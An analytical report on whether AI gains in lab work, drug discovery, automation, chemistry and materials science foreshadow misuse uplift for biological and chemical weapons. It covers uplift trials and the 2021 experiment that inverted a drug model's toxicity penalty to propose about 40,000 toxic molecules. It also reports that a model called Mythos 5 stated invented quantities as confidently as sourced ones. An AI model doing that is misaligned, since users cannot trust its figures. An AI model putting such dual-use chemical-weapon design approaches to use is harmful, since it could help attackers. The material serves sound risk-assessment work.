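Someone who relied on benchmarks in mid-2025 would have expected a large effect in Active Site's trial. METR, which evaluates AI models and helped run the trial, reports that the result surprised most subject experts and top forecasters, several of whom lowered their estimates of the current risk somewhat.

The forecasters overestimated both how many novices would succeed without AI and how much AI would help. They expected 12% to succeed without it, about twice the actual rate, and expected AI to more than double that 12%. Nobody had properly measured the success rate without AI before. METR considers this measurement one of the trial's main benefits, because people had disagreed about how capable novices were without AI. Experts would now have a much better idea of what a gain of, say, 15 percentage points in a later trial meant.

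Benchmark scores may still predict performance in the laboratory, since a leading indicator changes before the thing it predicts. If novices with 2026 models do much better at the bench, the high benchmark scores of 2025 will have come a year or more before the practical gains. If they do no better, the scores will look more like a false alarm. We cannot tell from one trial with one generation of models which of these will happen, or how long any delay would be.

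The reanalysis gives some reason to expect at least a partial improvement, because newer models no longer make some of the mistakes that held people back. How much that helps depends on how often people would have failed at later steps anyway. A novice with a perfect plan for assembling DNA would still have had to carry it out and then produce the virus, a step at which only 18% of the AI group succeeded.

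Tests that are closer to everyday laboratory work might also predict practical gains better. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw experimental data. OpenAI argues that older tests use charts and images selected for scientific papers, and so may miss the failed experiments and conflicting observations that researchers deal with every day. Its newer models do better on the benchmark than earlier ones but still fall short on some tasks. Romero-Severson and colleagues propose building benchmarks from the exact points at which AI helped or misled people in large trials. Developers could run such a test on each new model in days, with some evidence that the score reflects how much the model helps people at the bench.

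Active Site's trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work and cost $1.9 million. Four new frontier models came out while it was under way, and the results appeared six months after the last session. METR suggests running large trials about twice a year to check whether benchmarks are still a good guide, and using benchmarks for models released in between. It thinks a shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. METR's approach also assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a trial's results are worrying, which it can't do once anyone can download the model.

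A repeat of the trial would need many more people or an easier main outcome. A 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the internet group's 6.6% success rate would require roughly 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as Active Site had. Measuring success on individual tasks, or the number of steps completed, would require fewer people but would show less directly whether somebody could finish a whole project.

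Even a large trial could misrepresent what would happen outside it. METR points out that participants may be slow to learn how to use AI well, and that other developers may take months to build useful tools around a new model. Both would make a trial underestimate AI's eventual effect. But Active Site supplied the laboratory and all the materials, and it divided the work into separate tasks. A malicious novice would have to do all of this alone, so the participants' success rates were probably higher than such a person's would be. It is harder to say whether this makes the measured uplift too high or too low, since AI might also help a novice with those arrangements.

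### Trained people at the bench

All of these laboratory results are for novices. No published randomised trial appears to have measured how much AI helps experts in a wet lab, although an expert team may be the more serious threat and may benefit sooner. METR expects such trials to be substantially harder to run because experts are harder to recruit than undergraduates, original research has no agreed standard of success, and work closer to real dual-use research needs more careful oversight. METR wants researchers to start piloting designs now.

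Experts might get more from the same models. Hong and colleagues point out that trained researchers can ask precise questions and recognise wrong answers, both of which their participants found difficult. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 decisions from real drug discovery and genomics laboratories. Each agent chose the next experiment using the records that existed when the scientists had to choose. The two best agents, from OpenAI and Anthropic, met about 41% of the marking criteria. They were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next experiment.

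The agents did better when the researchers added a one-sentence hint, which suggests that the agents had the relevant knowledge but failed to apply it. An experienced scientist could often supply such a hint, but a novice probably would not know what to ask. The low scores may also slightly understate the agents' ability, because the criteria were based on what each laboratory had decided, and another choice might have been just as sensible.

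If experts gain more, the effect should be visible in ordinary laboratories, where trained people already use AI every day. OpenAI has reported that AI helped professionals improve established laboratory methods, but the overall evidence seems mixed. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a September 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory. Inexperience may therefore not be the only reason that good advice is hard to turn into faster physical work.

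## What speedups in drug discovery and laboratory automation show

Drug companies have trained scientists, well-equipped laboratories and a strong financial reason to use AI, so their results are a good place to check whether AI already speeds up physical work for people with the skill to follow its advice. At least one company reports finding molecules worth testing in much less time than usual, and molecules found with AI seem more likely to pass their first trial in people. But AI has not visibly improved the odds that a drug works in patients, and the industry as a whole now takes as long to develop drugs as at any time in the past decade.

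As Bilodeau (2026) notes in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, developing a drug can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion. Researchers first choose a target, usually a protein that plays a part in the disease. They look for a molecule that acts on the target, improve it until they have a candidate, and test the candidate in animals. Trials in people then usually have three phases. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives these general figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides on approval in the United States:

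| Phase | Participants | Main question | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 people | Is it safe, and at what dose? | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Does it seem to work? | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Does it work better than the alternatives, and is it safe at scale? | 25–30% |

### Finding a candidate sooner

Small companies use AI more often to design a molecule than to choose its target. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, describes a set of drug programmes carefully vetted to confirm that they used AI. In the largest group, AI designed a molecule, typically for a target that biologists already knew. In a smaller group, AI found the target, and in a handful of programmes it did both.

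Insilico Medicine, which builds its research around generative AI, belongs to the last group. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that it needs 12 to 18 months on average to reach a candidate ready for formal animal testing, compared with 2.5 to 4 years in traditional drug discovery. It makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules per programme. On these figures, AI makes this stage between 1.7 and 4 times as fast.

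Insilico reported these figures itself and had no control group. The company also decides when a molecule is good enough to count as a candidate. If it stopped improving its molecules a little earlier than competitors do, it would look faster at this stage and have more failures later.

There is less evidence that AI helps with the next stage, animal testing. Insilico has nominated 31 drug candidates, and 13 of them have clearance for human trials. Some of the other 18 may be too recent to have been cleared, so 42% is not a success rate. Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, quotes the company's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, as saying that AI helps a great deal up to the candidate stage, but that "after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic."

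The time from choosing a drug target to nominating a candidate could be a useful early sign of what AI does for expert teams, because it changes years before any drug is approved. The number of candidates is much less useful, because when ideas become easier to generate, companies can nominate more candidates without any of them being better. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that as the cost of generating a hypothesis approaches zero, the backlog moves to laboratory work.

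Investment is an even worse guide to progress. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) reports that venture capitalists have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, yet very few of the resulting medicines have got past Phase 2. *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026* (Dogum) reports that Isomorphic raised $5 billion in 2026. These sums reflect what investors expect, and investors base their expectations on the same announcements everyone else reads.

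### Safer molecules, but the same biology

The most widely cited success rates for AI drugs come from a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues and are now rather old. According to the review *Redefining drug discovery*, 24 AI-generated molecules had completed Phase 1 by the end of 2023, and 21 of them (88%) had succeeded, compared with historical estimates of 40–65%. In Phase 2 the success rate was about 40%, which is ordinary.

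With only 24 molecules, a 95% confidence interval for the Phase 1 rate is about 68% to 97%. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but how the molecules got onto the list might explain some of it. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* points out that companies use the label "AI-discovered" for very different amounts of AI involvement, and that much of the outcome data came from the companies themselves.

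Roland reports that small companies' AI programmes had a Phase 1 success rate of 75% over the most recent three years, well above the rate for similar companies' programmes without AI. The two groups did about equally well in Phase 2, and too few drugs have gone through Phase 3 for a comparison. Roland warns that the AI group is small. Success rates across the whole industry did not change from the year before.

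How much progress a 75% success rate shows depends heavily on the baseline. It is only five percentage points above the FDA's general figure of 70%. Roland's comparison with companies of the same kind and size is fairer, though companies that choose to use AI may differ from the others in staff, funding or the diseases they work on.

A sensible explanation for AI drugs doing well in Phase 1 but not in Phase 2 is that the two phases test different things. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer drug design, explains that Phase 1 mainly tests properties of the molecule, such as its safety and how the body handles it. AI is evidently good at designing molecules that do well on these measures. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which depends on whether scientists understood the disease.

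Better data might eventually help with that, but much of the existing data is too thin or too messy. Primack and Rychlewski quote the journalist Derek Lowe, who writes of the available cell data that "we don't know how to clean this stuff up" for AI, or whether that is even possible.

A higher success rate in Phase 1 yields more drugs even if the Phase 2 rate stays ordinary. Suppose 100 candidates enter Phase 1, half pass, and 40% of those pass Phase 2, which are roughly the historical rates that ProMarket gives. Twenty drugs pass both phases. If the Phase 1 rate rises to 75% and nothing else changes, 30 do. The ordinary Phase 2 rate also suggests that AI is not just getting weak drugs through Phase 1, because then the Phase 2 rate would have fallen.

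But companies would have to run 75 Phase 2 trials instead of 50 to get those extra ten drugs. If they could afford only 50, they would still get 20 drugs. Pearlman (2026), in *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, compares Phase 2 to a slow toll booth that a Ferrari gets through no faster than an old Toyota. The comparison is fair as long as the number of large trials is what limits the industry.

Some AI drugs have failed for the same reasons as other drugs. *AI in Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, reports that a Recursion Pharmaceuticals drug showed limited efficacy and that Exscientia stopped work on another after a competitor's results suggested that the approach did not work well. The developers of DSP-1181, another early AI drug, dropped it despite a good safety record in Phase 1. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* explains that such decisions can depend on competition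 and business strategy as well as on the molecule. Some drugs are therefore abandoned for reasons other than a failure of AI.

Phase 2 results are therefore a poor basis for the reassuring version of the early-warning argument. Primack and Rychlewski quote the phrase "disappointingly limited" from a 2026 journal article on AI's clinical impact. Limited clinical impact is mainly evidence that AI has not solved the problem of knowing which targets matter in human disease, rather than evidence that AI cannot yet do much in biology. AI could greatly help scientists design molecules or plan experiments even if this problem remained as hard as ever.

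### Rentosertib's long road

Insilico's drug rentosertib shows that a fast start can do little to shorten a whole drug programme. The drug is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. AI helped choose its target and design the molecule.

In a Phase 2 trial of 71 patients in China, those on the most promising dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is encouraging, but each of the four groups had only about 18 people, and the trial was mainly meant to check safety.

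In September 2026, Insilico Medicine announced that the first patient had received a dose in a Phase 3 trial. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. Proffitt reports the company's own timetable, which is at the slower end of that range:

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| AI identifies the target | End of 2019 |
| First Phase 3 patient | September 2026 |
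| Last Phase 3 patient joins | November 2028 |
| First results | December 2029 |
| Application for approval | March 2030 |
| Approval, if all goes well | September 2030 |

The trial needs 320 patients, each of whom takes the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. Recruiting them takes 26 of the 48 months between the first patient and approval, and a better molecule would not shorten that time. The company expects to need about 50 sites, so the average site has to recruit roughly one patient every four months.

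The rentosertib programme would take about 10 years and 9 months from target to approval. If AI saved one to three years at the start, the range implied by Insilico's general figures, the programme would have taken about 12 to 14 years without it. Making that stage up to four times as fast would therefore have shortened the whole programme by between 9% and 22%. The stage-share formula predicts a similarly limited overall saving whenever the faster stage is a small part of the work.

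AI could also shorten trials without becoming any better at biology. The venture capitalist Bijan Salehizadeh told Primack and Rychlewski that uses of AI in drug development would probably be superficial, such as help with statistics and writing documents for regulators. These uses would get medicines to patients sooner, but they would also create a false alarm for anyone who treated faster approvals as a sign of growing scientific ability. A regulatory reform that cut the waiting time could have the same effect without AI.

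An observer can just as easily underestimate AI progress by looking at total development times. Roland reports that longer trials, and longer gaps between them, slowed drug development in 2025. AI could have improved a great deal that year without the improvement showing in those times.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Takeda bought from Nimbus Therapeutics for $4 billion, may reach the market well before rentosertib. BioSpace describes the pill as designed with AI and reports that it has beaten a rival drug in a direct comparison. According to AJMC (2025), more than half of the patients who took it in Phase 3 trials had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks. AIAIAI.FYI expects an FDA decision in early 2027 and notes that no AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval as of October 2026.

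If the FDA approves zasocitinib, many people will probably call it the first AI drug. Whether they are right depends on the definition of "AI drug", because Nimbus combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. Insilico calls its trial the first Phase 3 trial of a drug driven by generative AI, a narrower claim that could be true even if zasocitinib reached Phase 3 earlier.

Either way, the approval would be little evidence of what AI can do in 2027. Takeda already owned the drug by January 2024, so the tools that helped to design it must be at least three years old. The delay is much longer for rentosertib. AI identified its target in 2019, so an approval in 2030 would come 11 years later.

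### An improved method in human hands

Laboratory experiments give much quicker feedback. In *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, tested whether GPT-5 could improve a standard method in molecular biology. The model proposed changes, scientists tried them, and the model used the results to propose more. After several rounds, the method was 79 times as efficient as the starting version.

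The conditions of the experiment matter as much as the result. OpenAI chose a harmless experimental system and a narrow task with a clear measure of success. Each experiment took only a day or two, so the model could learn from its mistakes quickly. Scientists gave it no scientific guidance beyond answering clarifying questions, so the ideas were fairly clearly the model's. But these scientists were professionals, and they did all the physical work in these rounds.

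The researchers first tested each proposal only once. When they retested the best ones from the main series, many had smaller effects. This often happens when people select the best of many noisy results, because some did well by chance. The 79-fold figure comes from repeated experiments, so it is more reliable than the early results. But OpenAI cautions that the improvements are specific to its set-up, and it does not expect one of the new techniques to replace the simpler standard method for most purposes.

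The number 79 measures how much usable product the scientists got from a fixed amount of starting material, not the time taken or the chance of finishing a project. A laboratory that often ran short of product with the old method could gain a lot, but one that already got enough would gain almost nothing.

The experiment does show that AI can contribute practical ideas that work when tested in a laboratory. Active Site's novices often received wrong advice and had no easy way to tell, whereas the trained scientists in this experiment tested every suggestion properly and told the model the results. This contrast fits the view that experts benefit first, though the two studies used different models and tasks.

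OpenAI's partners then built a robot that could carry out a method written in ordinary English. They gave it the standard method and a version that GPT-5 had improved, and compared its results with those of human scientists. The improved version did 2.4 times as well as the standard one when the scientists ran it and 2.1 times as well when the robot did, so the robot achieved most of the relative gain.

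In absolute terms, though, the robot produced only about a tenth as much as people did, a gap that a comparison of relative gains alone would have hidden. OpenAI suggests that the robot needs more precise liquid handling, better temperature control and some of the subtle techniques people use when handling cells. The last of these is tacit knowledge.

### How much a self-driving laboratory does by itself

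Automated equipment has long been common in laboratories, but most of it repeats steps set by a person. In a self-driving laboratory, software also chooses the experiments. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) applies the term only when software selects an experiment, machines carry it out, and the results determine which experiment comes next.

King traces the idea to Eve, a robot system for early drug discovery that he and his colleagues described in 2015. Eve tested compounds, learned from the results and picked the next ones to try. An earlier system, Adam, had made discoveries about yeast by proposing hypotheses and running experiments to decide between them.

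By King's definition, neither half of OpenAI's work was a self-driving laboratory. In the first half, software chose the experiments and people carried them out. In the second, a robot carried out experiments it had no part in choosing. King argues that machines can now do each component of science separately, and that the central problem is integrating them.

Self-driving laboratories also work within a defined range of experiments. A system that is excellent at one kind of assay might be useless for any other task. Someone usually has to choose the question, set up the equipment, supply the materials and deal with problems. King still ranks people above AI in flexibility and in what he calls tacit experimental understanding.

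This makes "human handling" a better measure than whether a laboratory calls itself autonomous. Suppose a laboratory automates 95 of the 100 steps in a procedure. Its staff might spend only a twentieth as much time at the bench as before. But if the other five steps take years of practice, the laboratory still needs equally skilled people, though fewer of them.

A fall in the number of hours worked is mostly a sign of expert uplift. A fall in the skill required would be more relevant to novices, but none of the drug-development measures can show it because trained people do the work in every case. A fairly direct test would be to ask people with no laboratory experience to use the automated system for a harmless task, then compare their results with those of professionals.

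The results would still come from a supervised facility, whose operators buy and maintain the equipment and decide who may use it. A beginner who succeeded there might not succeed elsewhere, and a malicious user would have to get past the operators. Automation could therefore remove the need for hands-on skill inside such laboratories long before it did so for the public.

Laboratory automation may also spread more slowly than software. Tomašev and colleagues argue that running AI-driven science at scale may depend on custom-made robots, and that physical testing is likely to remain expensive without major investment. A chatbot can gain millions of users in a week, while a laboratory has to order, install and calibrate every machine. That delay helps an early-warning system by giving observers time to see the technology working in a few places before it reaches many.

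### Who found the enzyme system

Even a real discovery can be hard to attribute to AI. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for gene editing. As of early October, the new system's function was unknown.

A dispute soon followed, which CNN covered in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

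The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said in September that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not see them. If that is true, two groups may have found the enzyme system independently, which is common in science. The world would then have learned of it anyway once the Copenhagen team published, and AI's contribution would be the time it saved, which nobody has measured.

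If Mestre is right about the human guidance, experts who knew where to look deserve much of the credit, and the result is evidence of uplift for experts rather than independent discovery by AI. The Copenhagen team is not a clean comparison either, because it had also used Claude in some way.

Anthropic's search had no control group either. A control would require giving a similar team the same databases and question, but ordinary software, and recording how much direction each team provided. Companies have little reason to fund this comparison, because their results seem more impressive without it.

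The "AI-discovered" label creates the same difficulty for drugs. Counting zasocitinib as an AI drug would change the success rate, and so few drugs are in late trials that a single case could change the conclusion.

### Ranking the measures

The table ranks the measures from drug discovery and automation by how well they seem to meet the four tests of a leading indicator. Such an indicator shares a cause with misuse uplift, changes before uplift does, helps estimate its size and gives few false alarms. The ratings are judgements, because nobody has checked any of these measures against actual misuse uplift.

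| Rank | Measure | Shared cause | Early | Size | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skill and handling that automation replaces | Good | Good | Fair | Fair |
| 2 | AI gains in harmless laboratory methods | Fair | Good | Poor | Fair |
| 3 | Time from target to candidate | Fair | Fair | Poor | Fair |
| 4 | Phase 1 success | Poor | Poor | Poor | Fair |
| 5 | Candidate counts and investment | Poor | Good | Poor | Poor |
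| 6 | Phase 2 success and approvals | Poor | Poor | Poor | Good |

Automation is first on the list because hands-on skill has been the hardest obstacle to remove with AI advice, and because a change would be visible in a few well-run laboratories before it became widespread. It is also the only measure on the list that could provide much information about novices. Its main weakness is that it would give a false warning if success in a supervised facility never spread to anyone else.

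Gains in laboratory methods rank second. They appear within weeks of a new model's release, and careful researchers can show that the ideas came from AI. But a figure such as 79 depends so heavily on the task and the starting point that it is almost useless for estimating the benefit elsewhere.

The fastest companies currently have the most reason to publish how long they took to find a candidate. This measure would deserve a higher rank if companies reported it in a standard way, including when work started and stopped and how many projects never produced a candidate.

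Phase 1 success and candidate counts are hard to rank as evidence. Phase 1 results are more reliable, but they arrive late and largely reflect whether a molecule is safe for patients, a requirement specific to medicine. Candidate counts are available early, but they rise whenever ideas become easier to generate or investors become more enthusiastic.

Approvals rank last because they come so late, even though they are the most trustworthy evidence that AI has helped patients. Anyone who waited for them would have learned almost nothing in the seven years between the identification of rentosertib's target and the drug's first Phase 3 patient. A jump in approvals in the early 2030s would mostly reflect work that companies are doing now, along with any changes regulators and trial managers make in the meantime.

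## How chemistry and materials differ from biology

The early-warning argument is meant to apply to chemistry and materials science as well as biology, but most of the evidence so far is from biology and medicine. Drug discovery is partly chemistry, since medicines such as rentosertib and zasocitinib are small molecules that chemists make. Designing a safe medicine requires predicting which molecules are toxic, and the same predictions could help someone who wants to make a toxic one. Chemistry, unlike biology, has an international inspection system, and its controls hinder unlawful users much more than lawful ones. Materials science has had some of AI's most publicised successes, but very little is known about whether they help with misuse.

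### A drug-discovery model in reverse

In 2021, the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological security asked a small drug-discovery company to explain how people might misuse its technology. The company's AI model proposed new molecules and penalised those it predicted to be toxic. For the conference, Fabio Urbina and colleagues reversed the penalty. The model then proposed about 40,000 molecules in under six hours. The team published the result in 2022 but withheld details of the method.

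The experiment is unusually clear evidence that AI helps users whatever their intent, because it required neither a second model nor a weapons specialist. Drug companies improve their toxicity predictions to protect patients, and each improvement would also make a search for toxic molecules more accurate. For this narrow task, beneficial progress is therefore a good indicator of dangerous capability.

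But a list of candidates is a long way from a weapon. Urbina and colleagues did not make any of the molecules or check whether anyone could. A molecule predicted to be toxic may be impossible to make, too unstable to use or harmless. Urbina told Chemistry World that there would obviously be "a number of false positives in these predictions".

False positives could easily make up most of such a list. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of the molecules a model evaluates are toxic enough to meet its threshold, and that the model correctly flags 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Only about 15% of the flagged molecules would then be real hits. In a list of 40,000, that would still be about 6,000 molecules, but identifying them would require laboratory work.

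A more basic objection is that malicious users already had enough dangerous molecules to choose from. In *A different shade of grey*, a reply to the experiment, von Csefalvay (2022) mocked the fear of AI inventing chemical weapons, "as if we didn't already have enough of them". The objection is strong for novices, because somebody who cannot make a known weapon gains very little from thousands of unfamiliar ones that might not work. It is weaker for a state programme, which already has the chemists and might value a substance that other countries are not prepared for.

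Scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, still take the experiment seriously. In their report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they treat it as a sign that AI can reduce the expertise people need to explore hazardous chemistry. They also suggest using similar tools for defence, to identify chemicals of concern before anyone else does.

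MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), a Japanese edition of an article on AI and biological weapons, also cites the 40,000 molecules near the top, although it adds that many scientists consider current safeguards sufficient. The experiment is poor evidence about biological weapons, because predicting whether a small molecule is toxic is a very different problem from designing a working organism.

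Brent and McKelvey make a similar leap when they argue that tacit knowledge is overrated in biology. One of their cases is a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. This shows that a determined individual can sometimes do difficult chemistry. It is much less clear whether such a person could also do difficult biology, because living material tends to behave less predictably.

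### Ten chemists and a handful of experts

Urbina's model was a specialised design tool. For general language models, some of the most direct evidence on chemistry comes from the system cards Anthropic published in 2026, but that evidence is based on very few people.

| Model and date | People who tested its chemistry | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Two experts | Similar strengths and weaknesses to biology |
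| Claude Mythos 5, June | A panel of experts, and a trial with ten PhD chemists | Near-specialist help for experts, moderate uplift in the trial |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Three experts | Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, one found it almost useless |

In the trial of Mythos 5, Anthropic gave seven chemists access to the model and three others access only to the internet. They worked separately on a planning task related to novel chemical weapons, and outside experts graded the results. All ten had doctorates in chemistry, but Anthropic calls them non-experts because weapons were not their speciality.

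Uplift was mostly moderate, and participants felt that the model had made up for expertise they lacked. The plans seemed plausible on paper, but they depended on untested physical assumptions and on producing material at a larger scale, and the model could not solve either problem.

A trial with ten people can produce a convincing result only if the two groups hardly overlap. Three people can be placed among ten ranks in 120 ways, so if AI made no difference, all seven chemists with the model would outscore all three without it only 0.8% of the time. If one of the three without the model instead outscored three of the seven with it, and nothing else changed, a result at least that favourable to AI would happen by chance 5.8% of the time, slightly above the usual 5% threshold for significance. Anthropic describes the uplift over the control group as significant, but it reports the general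 pattern rather than each person's score.

Mythos 5 had more problems in misuse testing than its results on harmless chemistry might suggest. Anthropic reports that the model scored 90.1% on a test of organic chemistry, but the people who tested it for misuse found that it made arithmetic errors, could not reliably write or check molecular notation, and gave different estimates when they repeated a question. It also stated invented quantities as confidently as those it had found in a source, so users had to redo the calculations to tell them apart.

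Anthropic found that the model was more useful to people who knew more chemistry. The model's instructions for larger-scale work were too general for anyone but a trained chemist to follow. These findings suggest that AI currently helps experts more than novices. The same may be true in biology, although the trial had no true novices for comparison.

The experts gave Mythos 5 higher ratings for chemistry than the median rating for biology, but the two groups may have been judging different things. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview in April, it asked chemistry experts to consider attacks with more than 3,000 casualties, and biology experts to consider events far worse than COVID-19. If it used similar definitions in June, the same rating meant help with a much smaller catastrophe in chemistry than in biology, so the higher ratings don't necessarily show that chemistry is the more urgent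 problem.

The September ratings are even harder to compare. On Anthropic's scale of 0 to 4, help comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's earns a 3, so the three chemistry ratings for Mythos 5.1 were apparently 3, 3 and 0, with a median of 3 and a mean of 2. The median rating in biology was 2, so chemistry looks more worrying by the median but not by the mean. The outside *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* recommends recruiting more experts and notes that Anthropic disclosed no independent check of its chemical and biological findings.

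Developers have generally tested biology in more detail than chemistry. In *Mind the Chemical Gap*, a commentary on chemical weapons monitoring, osint4cbrne argues that AI companies often use biology tests as a stand-in for both fields, which works only as long as ability in the two rises together. This criticism partly applies even to Mythos 5. Anthropic ran a chemistry trial, but all of the automated tests in its chemical and biological assessment were about biology, so a model that improved suddenly at chemistry alone might not score higher on any of them.

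### Controls that lawful users can satisfy

Historically, people who wanted to make highly toxic chemicals needed a lot of tacit knowledge, as well as ingredients, specialised equipment and suppliers. According to the OPCW, AI planning tools can now make some of the technical work easier and quicker. Lawful chemists benefit in the same way, so this part fits the idea of a shared bottleneck, although access to the materials does not.

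The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, prohibits the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. It also has three schedules listing specific toxic chemicals and their precursors, the ingredients used to make them. The strictest rules apply to chemicals with few or no peaceful uses, which countries may make only in small amounts for purposes such as medical research and protection against chemical weapons. Governments have to declare relevant facilities and activities, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can visit to check these declarations. The Biological Weapons Convention has no such inspectors.

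For a lawful laboratory or factory, these controls mostly mean licences and paperwork. An unlawful user cannot get a licence honestly and risks exposure by trying to obtain a controlled chemical. If AI halved the time needed to plan a chemical synthesis, the laboratory could start work sooner, but a malicious group might still be unable to get the chemicals. The laboratory's speedup would then greatly overstate the group's.

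Controls also make it riskier for unlawful buyers to learn by trial and error. If every order for a controlled chemical carried a 10% chance of exposing an unlawful buyer, the chance of going unnoticed through ten orders would be 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%. A licensed laboratory could place the same ten orders without this worry. AI-guided research often depends on repeated experiments, as when GPT-5 improved a laboratory method over several rounds, so lawful users are better placed to benefit from it.

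This obstacle mainly affects individuals and small groups. A state that wants chemical weapons can give its own laboratories whatever permits they need, although it still has to hide the work from inspectors and other governments. Progress in ordinary chemistry may therefore be a reasonable guide to what AI could do for a state programme.

*Mind the Chemical Gap* notes that a biological weapon can reproduce and spread. Because a chemical can't, the harm it does depends much more directly on how much of it somebody makes. Researchers who test a possible medicine usually need very little of it at first, so a drug company could find candidates several times faster without any improvement in large-scale production, which was one of the problems Mythos 5 could not solve. At least for large-scale production, AI progress in chemical manufacturing would be a more relevant warning sign than progress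 in early drug discovery.

Controls may not keep providing the same protection. OPCW's advisers say that automated laboratories are still most common in advanced research, but they expect wider commercial use, more remote customers and less reliance on human expertise. They think checks on who uses these services, and why, will become an important addition to the monitoring of chemicals and equipment. If those checks lag behind the technology, the obstacles facing lawful and unlawful users will become more alike, and beneficial progress will better predict misuse uplift.

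Some progress in AI chemistry should make misuse harder. About 90 governments send declarations to the OPCW. Nearly a third use non-standard formats, so staff have to enter their declarations by hand, and the longest declarations exceed 2,000 pages. The advisers recommend AI to help organise the declarations and find inconsistencies. They also see promise in AI that identifies unknown substances. Laboratories usually do this by comparing a sample's measurements with a reference library, but the libraries cover only a fraction of known molecules. AI can predict the measurements for many of the rest.

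These improvements mainly help people who are trying to prevent attacks. It would therefore make more sense to track progress in planning, production and detection separately than to count all AI progress in chemistry as a warning.

### Materials that exist only on a computer

In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced GNoME, an AI system that predicts which crystal structures should be stable. It generated 2.2 million new structures and predicted that 380,000 of them would be stable enough to be worth trying to make. By then, other researchers had independently made 736 of the structures.

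Researchers had made 736 of the roughly 380,000 structures that GNoME judged stable. That is about 0.2%, but it isn't a success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the others. The 736 materials are evidence that GNoME's predictions can be right. They provide little evidence of how much time AI saves, because the people who made them worked independently of GNoME.

A stable crystal is also not necessarily useful. Somebody has to find a way to make it, confirm its structure and check that it has the right properties for a battery, a computer chip or some other product. Smit and Garcia (2026), in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, argue that scarce data and the difficulty of synthesis make materials science a different problem from generating text or images. They think AI will produce real materials only when combined with a deep understanding of chemistry.

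In both GNoME and Urbina's experiment, AI quickly produced an enormous list of possibilities, and the length of the list was the most widely repeated number. Like the number of drug candidates, that length mostly reflects how easy it has become to generate ideas.

### The A-Lab and its correction

A paper published on the same day as the GNoME paper described the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. The A-Lab chose recipes for inorganic compounds, mixed and heated the ingredients, and analysed the products. When an attempt failed, software proposed another recipe. According to Chemistry World, the team reported that the laboratory ran by itself for 17 days, did 21 experiments a day and made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted.

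Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon raised serious concerns about the analysis of the A-Lab's results and examined it more fully with Leslie Schoop of Princeton University. In March 2024, they and others published *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. Some of the products seemed to be known compounds, and the software had misidentified others.

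The main difficulty was interpreting the results of X-ray diffraction, a standard technique for working out a crystal's structure from how it scatters X-rays. Helix (2026), a Northwestern University magazine, explains that an unusual pattern may come from either a new material or a mixture of two familiar ones. The A-Lab's software had to distinguish between these possibilities before anyone could count a success.

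The A-Lab team published a correction in January 2026. *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues) reports that the team rechecked the patterns by hand and removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake.

| | Original paper, November 2023 | Correction, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compounds attempted | 58 | 57 |
| Compounds made | 41 | 36 |
| Success rate | 71% | 63% |
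| Claim of novelty | "Novel" materials | New to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science |

Of the 40 successes that remained after the removal, the team confirmed 36 and found four inconclusive. Helix reports a misattribution rate of 12%, which matches the five compounds removed from the original 41. This is a little harsh, because inconclusive results aren't necessarily wrong and the fifth compound was removed for a different reason. Leeman and colleagues objected to more than the identity of a few samples, so the correction probably does not settle the whole dispute.

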